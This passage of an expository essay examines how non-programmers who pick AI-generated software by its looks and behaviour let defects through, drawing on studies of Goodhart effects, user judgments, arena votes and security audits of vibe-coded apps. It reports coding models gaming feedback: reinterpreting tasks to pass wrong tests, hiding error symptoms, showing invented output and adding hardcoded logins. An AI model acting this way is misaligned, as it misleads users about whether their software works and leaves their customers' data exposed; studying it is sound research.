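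*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the general result for outputs that score above a very high threshold, where a score is true quality plus an independent error. If large errors are rare enough (a light tail), the true quality of these outputs keeps rising with the threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, these outputs are on average no better than one picked at random, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. The result also applies to an owner who accepts the first page above her standard and keeps raising that standard.

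The automatic judges that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. But light tails guarantee improvement only if the errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. They describe a judge who scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but scores ordinary ones erratically. Above a certain score, nearly all the outputs are ordinary ones that this judge overrated by chance.

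Best-of-n selection can reduce accuracy even without further training of the model that writes the answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems many times and let an automatic judge pick. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network on typical answers and used its errors to detect unusual ones. Penalizing unusual answers kept accuracy on the school problems at 81.1% even with 512 answers. Picking the most typical answer, without using the judge's score, was also more accurate than letting the judge pick on all three sets of problems.

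Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality can change as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They propose finding the best *n* in advance by comparing the judge's scores with true quality on a sample. A company with a security team could do that, but the owner couldn't because she has no true scores to compare with.

She is also likely to combine the two methods, first throwing out pages with dead buttons and then picking the prettiest of those left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies automatic versions of this procedure. In a simulation, about 2% of the outputs that passed the filter were faulty, but their scores varied far more than those of the sound ones. When the procedure picked the top score from 8,192 candidates, the winner was faulty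 99.96% of the time. The effect was much smaller with real language models, where the share of faulty winners rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Using a different scoring model with the same candidates and filter lowered the share to 6.8%. The result therefore depends not only on the filter but also on how the final ranking treats the faulty outputs that pass it.

A person comparing four pages by eye is unlikely to reach the larger of these declines, but a tool that generated hundreds of pages and showed her only the one it scored highest could.

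### Keeping the better version

Most users refine one output instead of comparing several separate ones. A user names something she dislikes, the model changes it, and she keeps the better version. If each new version were an independent draw, this would be best-of-n sampling spread over time, and after sixteen versions she would have the best of the sixteen.

Successive edits can change quality more than picking from fresh outputs does, because edits build on each other. Suppose each of sixteen edits changes visible and hidden quality by random amounts, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two changes have a correlation of −0.3. If the user keeps only the edits that look like improvements, visible quality rises by about 3.2 on average and hidden quality falls by about 0.96. If she instead picks the best-looking of sixteen fresh pages, visible quality rises by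 1.77 on average and hidden quality falls by 0.53. The example overstates the effect of late edits, which in reality have less left to improve. Wachi and colleagues also suspect that repeated steering towards a high score amplifies faults more than independent draws do, but their results don't cover that case.

Complaints about symptoms are also a problem because hiding a symptom can look the same to the user as fixing its cause. Suppose customers sometimes see an error message when they book, because two of them chose the same slot and the database refused the second booking. The owner asks the model to get rid of the error. The model could remove each slot from the page as soon as someone books it, which fixes the cause. It could also suppress the message and show a confirmation anyway, so that the second customer turns up for an appointment that doesn't exist. In both cases, the owner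 sees only that the message is gone. If she keeps the version that suppresses the message, the defect remains but she can no longer see it.

Suppose the model removes the cause in 60% of its attempts, hides the symptom in 20% and changes nothing visible in the other 20%. The user rejects the last group and tries again, so a quarter of the repairs she accepts only hide the symptom. After ten accepted repairs, if the outcomes are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one only hides the symptom. These percentages are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the model sometimes hides symptoms and the user can't tell the difference.

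Her complaint can also be wrong. She might make a test booking for three o'clock, forget about it, and then complain that the page won't let her book that time. The page is working correctly, but the quickest way to satisfy her is to allow double bookings.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how coding models respond to mistaken complaints of this kind. They took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two test cases in each, so that a correct program would fail both. After every attempt, they showed the model one failed test and let it revise its program. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had fewer correct programs after revising than before. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse with each revision, although it kept improving when the tests were right.

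This is *reward hacking* within a single session. The program does better on the signal the model can see and worse at what the signal stands for, while the model's weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to help sort the bad revisions, and its labels matched their own in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, few revisions were crude tricks such as writing the expected answer directly into the code. In 40% to 70% of the bad revisions, the model had reinterpreted the task, so the program solved a different problem. Someone reading the code might well mistake such a revision for an honest correction, and someone who only runs the program has even less information to judge it by.

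GPT-5 often undid a bad change when a later test contradicted it, and it made bad revisions on only 30 of the problems, compared with 57 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The owner can't count on a later test to expose a bad change. Once the page lets her book three o'clock, she has no reason to complain again, and she may not find the error until two customers arrive for the same appointment.

The judge in such a loop can also be a language model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model revises an essay and another scores it. The scores can keep rising while the essay, as its users would judge it, stays the same or gets worse. The problem was milder with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, so better models may help, and the models that have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be harder to mislead. But even a better model can't tell from the complaint alone whether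 the owner has found a bug or forgotten her own booking, so it would have to check the bookings or ask her.

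## What non-experts notice when they judge generated code

How much the shop owner improves her page by choosing depends on which defects she notices. The percentages given so far for what she notices are invented. Few researchers have measured what people who can't read code notice, and the largest collections of judgments come from voters who are often programmers or whose skills are unknown.

### Searching for errors in data analyses

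Virk and Liu (2025) ran the most direct test in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for a hypothetical TV company. An AI had written and run code to answer questions such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. The setting is realistic, since 18 of 26 professionals across their two surveys said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

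Virk and Liu gave participants more reason to look for mistakes than almost anyone has when inspecting a booking page. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants caught no flaw consistently, and many flaws were noticed by only one person. All ten missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to an unsound decision if unnoticed.

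A lack of technical knowledge only partly explains this. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants didn't notice. In another, it looked for the combination of advertising and other factors that would maximize sales, but considered only values that the company had already tried. Nobody raised the possibility of spending more on advertising than ever before, though this is an obvious idea for someone in marketing.

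Participants could also criticize technical content. Of the 79 flaws they identified, 72% involved data science in some way. Some of their other objections were wrong. One participant thought a model's test data should outnumber its training data, when the usual practice is the reverse. If people raise mistaken objections equally often against sound and flawed analyses, the only effect is extra tries.

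We can turn the detection rates into rough acceptance ratios by assuming that everyone who notices a flaw rejects the analysis, and that everyone else accepts it as readily as a sound one. A flaw that half of users notice then has a ratio of 0.5. If 30% of the AI's analyses had that flaw, 18% of the accepted ones would still have it. In ordinary use, where nobody pays people to find mistakes, fewer users would probably notice the flaw, and its ratio would be closer to 1, which is the ratio for a flaw that nobody notices.

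### What is wrong and what is missing

Participants flagged explicit errors, such as faulty logic, more often than omissions. When the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales, it left out any measure of marketing's delayed effect, and no participant named a variable it should have added. Most participants also missed that its explanation of the sales peaks ignored the time of year, although seasonal sales are basic knowledge in their profession.

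Readers can object to an explicit error, but to notice an omission they need some idea of what should be there, which a specification would have supplied. Software that runs can also hide omissions. In the *FlowCheck* experiments, three AI systems each built a scheduling application that allowed a speaker only one slot. All three dropped that rule when a later request allowed several speakers per slot, and the interface kept working. A user would discover the loss only by trying to book the same speaker twice.

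The shop owner's two worst problems, the double bookings and the exposed phone numbers, come from checks or protections the code leaves out. She knows that two people can't have the same appointment, just as the marketing professionals knew about seasonal sales, but she may not think of it while looking at a calendar that works.

### Clearer explanations

Virk and Liu thought people might be overlooking flaws they could understand either because the AI's decisions were hard to see in paragraphs of text or because people couldn't imagine what else the AI could have done. For a second survey, they recruited 18 people with the same kind of background and generated new analyses, now divided into clearly separated steps. For half the tasks, each participant also saw two plausible alternatives to every decision the AI had made.

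With separate steps, eight out of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five out of ten in the first survey. By the same rough conversion, the acceptance ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the share of accepted analyses with the flaw falls from 18% to about 5%. But the groups are tiny, and a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in seven even if the formatting made no difference. This was also the only flaw for which the formatting made a substantial difference.

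When participants also saw the alternatives, only four out of nine noticed the single price. On three of the tasks, technical alternatives seem to have distracted people from simpler flaws. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps just seeing other options made people think harder. Some participants used the alternatives well and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

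The two surveys had 28 participants in total, all from one line of work. The model that wrote the analyses, Llama 3.1 70B, is far weaker than current models, which probably make fewer errors of this kind. The remaining errors may be no easier to notice, since people have less reason to check an analysis that is otherwise good.

The participants also never saw the code or a working program. They read explanations that Virk and Liu had checked and corrected where necessary, so these were more accurate than the explanations an ordinary user can count on. But several participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of statistical terms. The shop owner has something like those results, because she can press the button and see what happens.

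### Knowing that code is flawed and dealing with it

People can know that generated code is often flawed and still be unable to do much about it. *From Prompting to Verification*, the survey of vibe coders, compared 54 people who had never trained or worked as programmers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. All three groups rated the quality of generated code about equally, with no significant difference on any of the six questions about quality. They tended to agree that the code can be clean and well structured, and that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed.

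The groups did differ in how they check and debug generated code. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging by hand. They were also more likely than novices or professionals to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. The median non-developer agreed that they do this, the median novice was neutral, and the median professional disagreed. About 45% of professionals said they always check generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers.

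These differences are modest. Group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and 7% in answers about giving up. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trust code they don't fully understand, or in how often they run code without checking it first. The median member of every group agreed with the statement "I usually run the code once to see if it works." Accepting code by inspection is therefore common among professionals too, although they have other methods to fall back on.

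The researchers then tested whether the label "professional" matters in itself. They used regression, which estimates how strongly one factor goes with an outcome when the others stay the same. After they accounted for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they coded with and without it, the group no longer predicted any of the three behaviours.

People who spent more hours coding without AI tended to report prompting again less and checking more. Each step up the hours scale was associated with about 15% lower odds of a higher answer on prompting again and about 15% higher odds of one on checking. People who had been vibe coding for longer also relied less on prompting again. Nothing in the model significantly predicted who gives up.

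More vibe coding may not teach the shop owner to check code. People who coded more without AI tended to check more, but neither more weekly hours of vibe coding nor a longer history of it went with significantly more checking. Almost half of the non-developers never code without AI, whereas about half of the professionals do so for at least 11 hours a week. Because practice and profession overlap this much, 162 people are too few to separate their effects well. The survey was also taken at one moment, so it can't show whether practice makes people check more or careful people practise more.

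All of these figures are self-reported. Professionals know they are supposed to check code, which may have affected their answers. Professionals may also take "checking" to mean reading the code, while non-developers take it to mean clicking around. The groups themselves are somewhat uncertain, since a quarter of the 96 people who classified their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, changed their answer. The agreement about quality may only mean that everyone has read the same warnings about AI. The questions were too general to show whether a non-developer who calls generated code fragile could say where it is likely to break.

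### Confidence, acceptance and performance

People judged generated code by its results before vibe coding. In 2022, Advait Sarkar and other researchers described spreadsheet users "eyeballing" results. A year later, Neil Perry and colleagues drew attention to overconfidence about security. *From Prompting to Verification* summarizes this research as showing that users tend to rate generated code as more secure than it is. It adds that no study has directly measured how the gap between confidence and quality varies with experience, so we don't know whether the shop owner is more overconfident than a programmer.

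Programmers' acceptance isn't a reliable measure either. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. People were more productive with models that scored higher on standard coding tests.

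However, how often people accepted a model's suggestions or copied code from its answers correlated only with how helpful they thought the model was, and did not reliably predict how well they did on the tasks. If the same holds for whole programs, a high acceptance rate could reflect how useful a tool seems rather than how much it helps. The comparison has limits, because accepting a suggested line of code is a smaller decision than putting a booking page online, and the people in this experiment could read the code they accepted.

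### Votes between two working programs

Researchers have since collected thousands of votes from people who tried two complete programs and chose the one they thought was better. If they judged only by appearance, whether a program worked would not affect their votes.

For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site where two anonymous models answer the same request and the user can run both programs before voting. In five months they collected 4,731 usable votes. They also asked two experienced programmers to try the programs from 470 sessions without seeing the votes. One agreed with the original voters 80% of the time and the other 86%, about as often as the two programmers agreed with each other (83%).

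That is a good result for quick judgments, since 72% of the recorded interactions with the programs lasted 30 seconds or less. One user tested the form by planning an event with a placeholder name, and only then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. But the voters came from open-source communities and included 15 volunteers whom Zhuo and colleagues had recruited for their programming expertise. The two experts had at most ten minutes per comparison and were told to judge by running the programs. Their agreement with the voters doesn't show that either group would have noticed an exposed database.

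*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker agreement. Two experts tried 100 pairs of web pages from another voting site and agreed with the original voters on only 53% of them. Much of the disagreement was about ties, and agreement rose to 77% without them. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of all pairs and on 91% without ties.

Li and colleagues then wrote a checklist for each of 50 requests, covering what the user wanted, how the page should look and how it should behave. Using the checklists, two annotators agreed on 92% of the pairs, including ties. Such a checklist is a specification because it is based on the request, not on either page. The checklists made the annotators more consistent but not necessarily right, since both would overlook anything a checklist left out.

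In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a web application's looks, its usability and how well it met the user's requirements together predicted most of people's votes. An automatic tester clicked through each application and scored the three qualities separately. The average of the three scores picked the same winner as people did in 168 of 197 pairs (85%), and in 74% of pairs where the two applications had nearly equal scores. Other annotators had first corrected votes that looked irresponsible, so the scores would probably match the original votes somewhat less well.

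The average doesn't show how much each of its parts contributes, but other results suggest that appearance alone would predict preferences less well. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested AI judges that saw only screenshots of the pages from *WebDevJudge*. All of them predicted the experts' preferences poorly, probably because some preferences depend on how a page behaves or whether it does what the user asked. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, most AI judges predicted people's votes better when given the results of running the programs as well as the code. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, rose from 55% to 64%. But those results often included screenshots, so part of the gain may come from seeing what the program looks like.

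Voters can still prefer a program that looks better but works worse. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, Liu and colleagues found only one in which the voter disagreed with the automatic tester. The voter chose the application with the more polished interface, even though it crashed when used for its main purpose and the plainer one worked. The voter may not have encountered the crash, or may have thought it would be easy to fix. A single case is too little evidence for a theory, and if anything, one disagreement in 50 suggests that people seldom prefer a much worse program for its looks.

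Liu and colleagues also measured the correlation between looks and usability. Across models it was 0.85, so a model whose applications look better on average usually also makes applications that are easier to use. Across individual applications it was only 0.36. The lower figure is the relevant one for the shop owner because she chooses between individual pages. If it also held among four pages written for the same request, picking the best-looking one would raise usability by about 0.37 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.03 if she could pick the most usable one directly. She would therefore do much better to try all four pages than to compare their designs.

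### How much correctness counts

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked at correctness more directly. It related models' ratings from over 800,000 votes on coding questions at LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, to two test scores. These were how often a model's code passed functional tests and how often it followed an additional instruction about how to write the code, such as a line-length limit or a documentation style.

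A mixture of the correctness and instruction-following scores predicted the ratings better than either score alone. On practical programming tasks, the best mixture gave instruction following a weight of 40% or 70%, depending on the measure of correlation. When Zhong and colleagues used each score separately, instruction following was the better predictor on practical tasks by one of these measures, and correctness was better on contest problems. Correctness therefore predicts votes, which counts against the view that users respond only to appearance. Instruction following also predicts votes, and an owner who wants no Sunday appointments can judge that too.

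The result applies to models, not individual votes. A model that writes correct code is probably better in other ways too, such as explaining itself clearly, and voters may have rewarded those. Many voters also presumably read the code when they compared answers in the chat, whereas people who can't read code would have no preference about details such as line length.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) gathered over 11,604 votes from people using a coding assistant, and its ranking of ten models differed from those of standard tests. Zhong and colleagues describe the correlation between this ranking and popular tests of correctness as weak or even negative. The difference may arise because the work people do with an assistant doesn't much resemble a typical test problem. Even so, it means that correctness on a test can differ from the correctness a user cares about.

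Correctness can decide a vote only if the voter notices the difference while trying the programs. Zhuo and colleagues report that experts and voters disagreed mainly when both programs ran successfully but handled inputs, error messages or the order of steps differently. As models improve, such pairs will become more common, and both programs will still be working after half a minute of clicking. The vote then depends on looks and convenience, even if one program would double-book customers a month later.

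Security hardly affects these comparisons. The applications that Liu and colleagues tested had only a front end, the part that runs in the user's browser, so none of them could have exposed a database of phone numbers on a server. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the publicly deployed applications it studied. A voter who prefers the safer of two programs after 30 seconds most likely chose it for a reason other than security.

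## Which defects remain in software accepted by its looks and behaviour

The 91% figure comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, probably the most thorough audit of finished vibe-coded software so far. Such applications rarely carry a label, so the researchers searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces left by two tools. Claude Code leaves a configuration folder, and Lovable, a service that builds web applications from prompts, leaves its name in a hidden author field. The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers removed those that were tiny, enormous, barely documented or meant as tutorials, then kept only projects in which AI had written the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications.

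Nearly all of these were web applications, and 984 were running at a public address. The researchers picked 200 of those at random. Two AI systems audited each application twice, with different security instructions each time, and together produced 11,150 raw findings. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. An AI agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe against the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every remaining case and counted only the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable.

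Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one such flaw, and half of those had six or more. The two reviewers rated 18% of the flaws critical, 47% high and 9% low. To check what the method might miss, two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing that wasn't already on the list.

We can't tell from the audit who accepted these programs, or whether they read the code first. People who publish their code on GitHub are probably more technical than the shop owner. The audit also had no comparison group of hand-written applications, so the 91% doesn't show that vibe-coded software is worse than other software. The researchers list industry figures in which faulty access control affects under 4% of applications, compared with 64% of those they audited, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the methods differ so much.

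A press article, *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026), cited this study when reporting that nine in ten of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source applications had a vulnerability. But the researchers audited only 200 of the 9,041 applications they collected. Allowing for sampling error, their result suggests that roughly 86% to 94% of the 984 publicly running web applications were vulnerable. We can infer little from it about the other 8,000 or so.

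### Open doors that nobody tries

Faulty access control was the most common problem, with 339 flaws. The shop owner would miss it because she tests the page as herself. To notice it, she would have to bypass the page and query the database directly, as a stranger might.

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains that applications using Supabase, the database service that Lovable connects to most often, query the database straight from the visitor's browser, using a key that anyone can find in the page's source code. The key is meant to be public. Rules in the database protect the data by controlling who may read which rows. If those rules are missing or too loose, the page looks the same and works just as well.

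Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. On 24,664 of the sites, the first page view delivered database entries to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and on 7,403 those entries included email addresses. Some of the addresses were public contacts or test data, so these counts aren't a confirmed leak rate. The sample also isn't representative of all Lovable projects, and the firm sells security audits. But it also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, which are unlikely to have been published on purpose.

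One of the best-documented incidents involved Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026. The security firm Wiz discovered that anyone could read and change all of the platform's data, as it describes in *Hacking Moltbook*. The data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that an intruder could have impersonated popular agents and rewritten posts without logging in. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said on X that he hadn't written a single line of the code by hand. Wiz found the database key within minutes while browsing as an ordinary visitor, and Moltbook secured the database within hours of the firm's warning, according to CPO Magazine. By then some 17,000 people had agents on the site, which had kept working despite the open database.

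Faulty logins can be just as hard to notice. In one application from the audit, the agent had left a note in the code to add the password check later, but nobody did, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. A developer testing the login would have noticed the flaw only by entering a wrong password.

A feature can work because a secret key is exposed. An application that uses a paid AI service needs a secret key, and if the agent puts it in code that runs in the browser, the feature works immediately but every visitor can copy the key. The owner may first learn of the exposure from her bill. Written instructions to protect the key don't always prevent this. In one audited project, the agent followed a written instruction to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter a few places along the alphabet.

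Missing input checks led to injection flaws in 54% of the audited applications. Such a flaw lets a visitor type commands where the program expects ordinary data. For example, the owner of a booking app types "Anna" into the name field and sees a booking for Anna. An attacker could type a short program instead, and it might run in the owner's browser when she opens her list of bookings. Her own test would show no sign of this, and the missing check may even make the page feel smoother.

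### What users see and what agents work on

Security is only part of the problem. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications step by step with five AI coding tools and recorded every failure along the way. The group sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns:

1. layouts that don't match the request
2. mishandled state, such as the order of items in a list
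3. wrong business rules
4. database mistakes
5. failed connections to outside services
6. security vulnerabilities
7. repeated code
8. losing track of a large codebase when changing it
9. poor handling of errors

According to the group, many of these failures happen because users describe what they see on the screen, while agents work on the code. When the shop owner says the confirmation looks wrong, the agent has to guess which part of the program is causing the problem.

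Programmers have always written silent bugs, so Columbia DAPLab goes too far in contrasting the visible bugs of traditional software with the silent ones of vibe coding. Some of the group's own examples are also hard to miss, such as a calendar that lists all its days in one vertical line. The group's nine patterns describe what agents got wrong during development, including much that a user would reject on sight. The group doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and the tests date from November 2025, so current agents may well do better.

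Software with a wrong business rule can pass a sensible test. In one of the group's examples, a shop offers 10% off the whole order when the total exceeds $40, but the agent applies the discount only to individual items that cost more than $40. If the owner tests the shop with one $50 item, she sees the correct price of $45. A customer who buys two $25 items should also pay $45 but is charged $50, and may never work out why.

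Other faults depend on rare circumstances. Suppose a fault affects one booking in 200. If the owner makes ten test bookings, she has about a 95% chance of seeing no problem, so she is almost as likely to accept this page as one without the fault. After 500 real bookings, there is about a 92% chance that the fault has affected at least one customer. In practice the odds are often worse, because people tend to repeat the same ordinary test while customers do unexpected things.

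Agents also write code that catches an error and then hides it. In a journal application that Columbia DAPLab describes, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. When the request failed, the program recorded the error in the browser's developer console, which most users never open, and left the word "Generating…" on the screen. A user who waited long enough would suspect a fault. A failure in an application from the security audit was harder to notice. The application's code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and when the call failed, the surrounding code let the program continue storing secrets without effective encryption.

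Invented data can hide a failure even better. In another version of the journal example, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real key for the AI service, so every request failed. The application then displayed a ready-made sentence that began "Today was a good day". A user who had just written a cheerful test entry could easily mistake this for a summary. A second, gloomier entry would reveal the failure, but a user who thinks the feature works has little reason to write one.

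Poor accessibility stays hidden because the person testing the page usually doesn't need accessibility features. A developer can make a coloured box react to mouse clicks without marking it as a button in the code. The owner clicks it and gets her confirmation, but a blind customer's screen reader may not announce it, and someone who navigates by keyboard may not be able to reach it. Pale grey text that looks elegant to her may be illegible to a customer with weak eyesight. None of Columbia's nine patterns covers these problems, and the security audit didn't cover them either, so neither source shows how common they are.

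Code that is hard to change causes no visible problems when the user accepts it. A program with one copy of a function and one with five can behave identically until the function has to change. The user then depends on the agent to find every copy. In the audit, 110 flaws (9%) arose because an agent changed one part of a program and not the others. In one application, a new check protected a newly added set of functions, but 11 older ones stayed open to anyone. Columbia DAPLab found that failures became more frequent as the number of files grew, and the median application in the GitHub collection had 100 files. Better agents may reduce this problem, since the user doesn't have to edit the code herself, but she can't tell in advance how much trouble the next change will cause.

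### Did users' choices favour these defects?

The audit's 91% doesn't show whether choosing by appearance is why people end up with insecure software, because it is compatible with different rates of vulnerability in the model's raw output. If people were equally likely to accept vulnerable and sound applications, 91% of the raw output would be vulnerable too. If they were half as likely to accept a vulnerable one, the raw rate would be about 95%, and if they were twice as likely, about 83%.

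The rate of flawed applications before users select anything may well be that high. Suppose an application has ten places where a flaw could arise, and the model gets each one wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Then 89% of its applications will have at least one flaw.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) examines applications that two coding tools built from 100 fixed descriptions, with no user choosing among versions. The 200 applications built without security instructions had about 20 scanner findings each. Many concerned missing protective settings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. Confirmed flaws come in smaller sets, such as the 51 that *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) reports in six applications generated without security instructions. Andročec also cites BaxBench, a test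 in which attackers could exploit about half of the generated server programs that worked correctly.

Comparing these numbers with the audit's shows little about whether users' choices removed defects, because the scanners and the human reviewers looked for different things, used different severity ratings and examined different applications. The finished applications had fewer problems overall, with about 6 flaws each compared with about 20 findings in each unselected application. But they had a higher number of serious problems per application, with 3.9 flaws rated high or critical compared with about 1.5 high-severity findings.

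The audit's researchers also replayed 70 of the flaws, which came closer to measuring a base rate. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same functionality, with a short prompt like a non-expert's. In 54 of 210 runs (26%), the same or a similar flaw returned. No user accepted or rejected anything in these runs, so the model can produce such flaws fairly often without any selection by users. The rate for ordinary requests may be lower, because the researchers chose requests that had already led to a flaw. They also used a newer model than the original developers could have had.

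Across all eight set-ups tested, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk for about a fifth of the flaws recorded in its runs. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, and a user who never opens the code won't see a comment there.

The audit contains hints of selection in both directions. Only 13 flaws came from invented technical details, such as the nonexistent encryption function. The researchers explain that many such mistakes break the program, so developers get them corrected, and only those that cause no obvious error remain. Rejecting broken versions probably did remove defects in these cases, though nobody counted how many there were to begin with.

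Another 100 flaws arose when an agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case a login kept failing, and the agent added a second way in with a fixed username and password. The user had complained about the error, so a version without it counted as an improvement. Database rules may create a similar bias. The owner complains when a rule that is too strict makes bookings vanish from her screen, but a rule that is too loose never bothers her, so she may end up with looser rules than the model would have produced on average. But flaws of this kind also returned in 13 of 27 replayed runs, with no user to please, so at least part of the problem lies with the model.

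More than half of the flaws (55%) broke security rules that nobody had stated and that often have no effect on visible behaviour. The simplest explanation is that the model produced these flaws and users accepted them at about the same rate as everything else. This is an inference from how the flaws work, since no one has measured the acceptance ratio.

To measure it, researchers would need the outputs that users rejected as well as those they accepted, for the same requests. In the earlier example of 1,000 booking pages, each defect leaves a different trace:

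| Defect | Share of accepted pages | Share of rejected pages |
|---|---|---|
| Dead button | 6% | 56% |
| No access control | 30% | 30% |
| No validation check | 27% | 14% |

A difference between the shares of accepted and rejected pages with a defect would show that users' choices had made it more or less common. Auditors shouldn't know which pages users had accepted. The accepted and rejected pages also have to come from matching requests. Otherwise, a careless user might write requests that lead to more flaws and also accept almost anything, which would make acceptance look harmful even if it had no effect. Reliably distinguishing a defect rate of 30% from one of 40% would take about 350 accepted and 350 rejected pages, and more if several came from the same request.

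Refinement makes this harder, because a rejected third version and an accepted fourth would mostly have the same flaws. Researchers would do better to check whether each change added or removed a flaw and whether the user kept that change.

No published study appears to have made either comparison, but some of the data may already exist. Each vote that Zhuo and colleagues collected for *BigCodeArena* has a winner and a loser for the same request, so someone could audit both programs. The test would be imperfect, because many of the voters could program and a quick vote requires less commitment than putting a page online. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected might allow the comparison of individual changes, although they also come from developers.

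### When little is at stake

Many surviving defects do little harm. Karpathy originally had throwaway weekend projects in mind, and code that will soon be deleted doesn't need to be tidy. Only 11% of the 9,041 applications on GitHub had a working public link, and most of the rest may never have had a user besides their author.

Public applications often contain nothing worth stealing. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with AI coding tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. One of the exposed applications was a plan for a couple's holiday in Belgium, including hotel and dinner reservations. The chief executive of Replit, one of the platforms, replied that people are supposed to be able to open public applications. That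 is a fair point about applications that their owners meant to publish, but some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so not every owner had chosen to publish.

The same search found conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a similar mixture among applications built with xAI's Grok. Many were harmless, but one exposed a clinical briefing about a patient in intensive care. Even a low share of sensitive applications can mean thousands of them, and the people whose records they expose had no say in accepting the software.

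Size is only a rough guide to the risk. Audited applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had about two flaws on average, compared with twelve in those with more than 20,000 lines, but a single open database is enough to expose every customer. Whose data an application holds matters more, and a non-expert can judge this without reading any code. However, the answer can change after she has accepted the program. KIberblick warns about prototypes that drift into real use. A booking page full of invented names is harmless until the first customer enters a real phone number, and the owner cannot see from the screen that the risk has changed.

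## What choosing can achieve without instructions

So far, the shop owner's choices have mostly filtered out some defects and missed others. But looking at versions can also show people what they want. The owner might never have mentioned Sundays if a page hadn't offered Sunday appointments, and the developer of the chat application noticed that it needed a stop button only while using it.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

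To write a specification, people have to know what they want before they see a result, and psychologists have found that they often don't. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which equivalent ways of asking for a preference produced contradictory answers.

In one experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets. The safer bet gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and otherwise they lost 24. The riskier one gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and otherwise they lost 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price for the riskier one. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. Two economists, David Grether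 and Charles Plott, ran their own experiments hoping to discredit this result, but they found the same contradiction.

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, especially in complex and unfamiliar decisions such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. Booking software is unfamiliar to the shop owner. If she wrote down her requirements before seeing any page, she might commit to features she would drop after five minutes of use.

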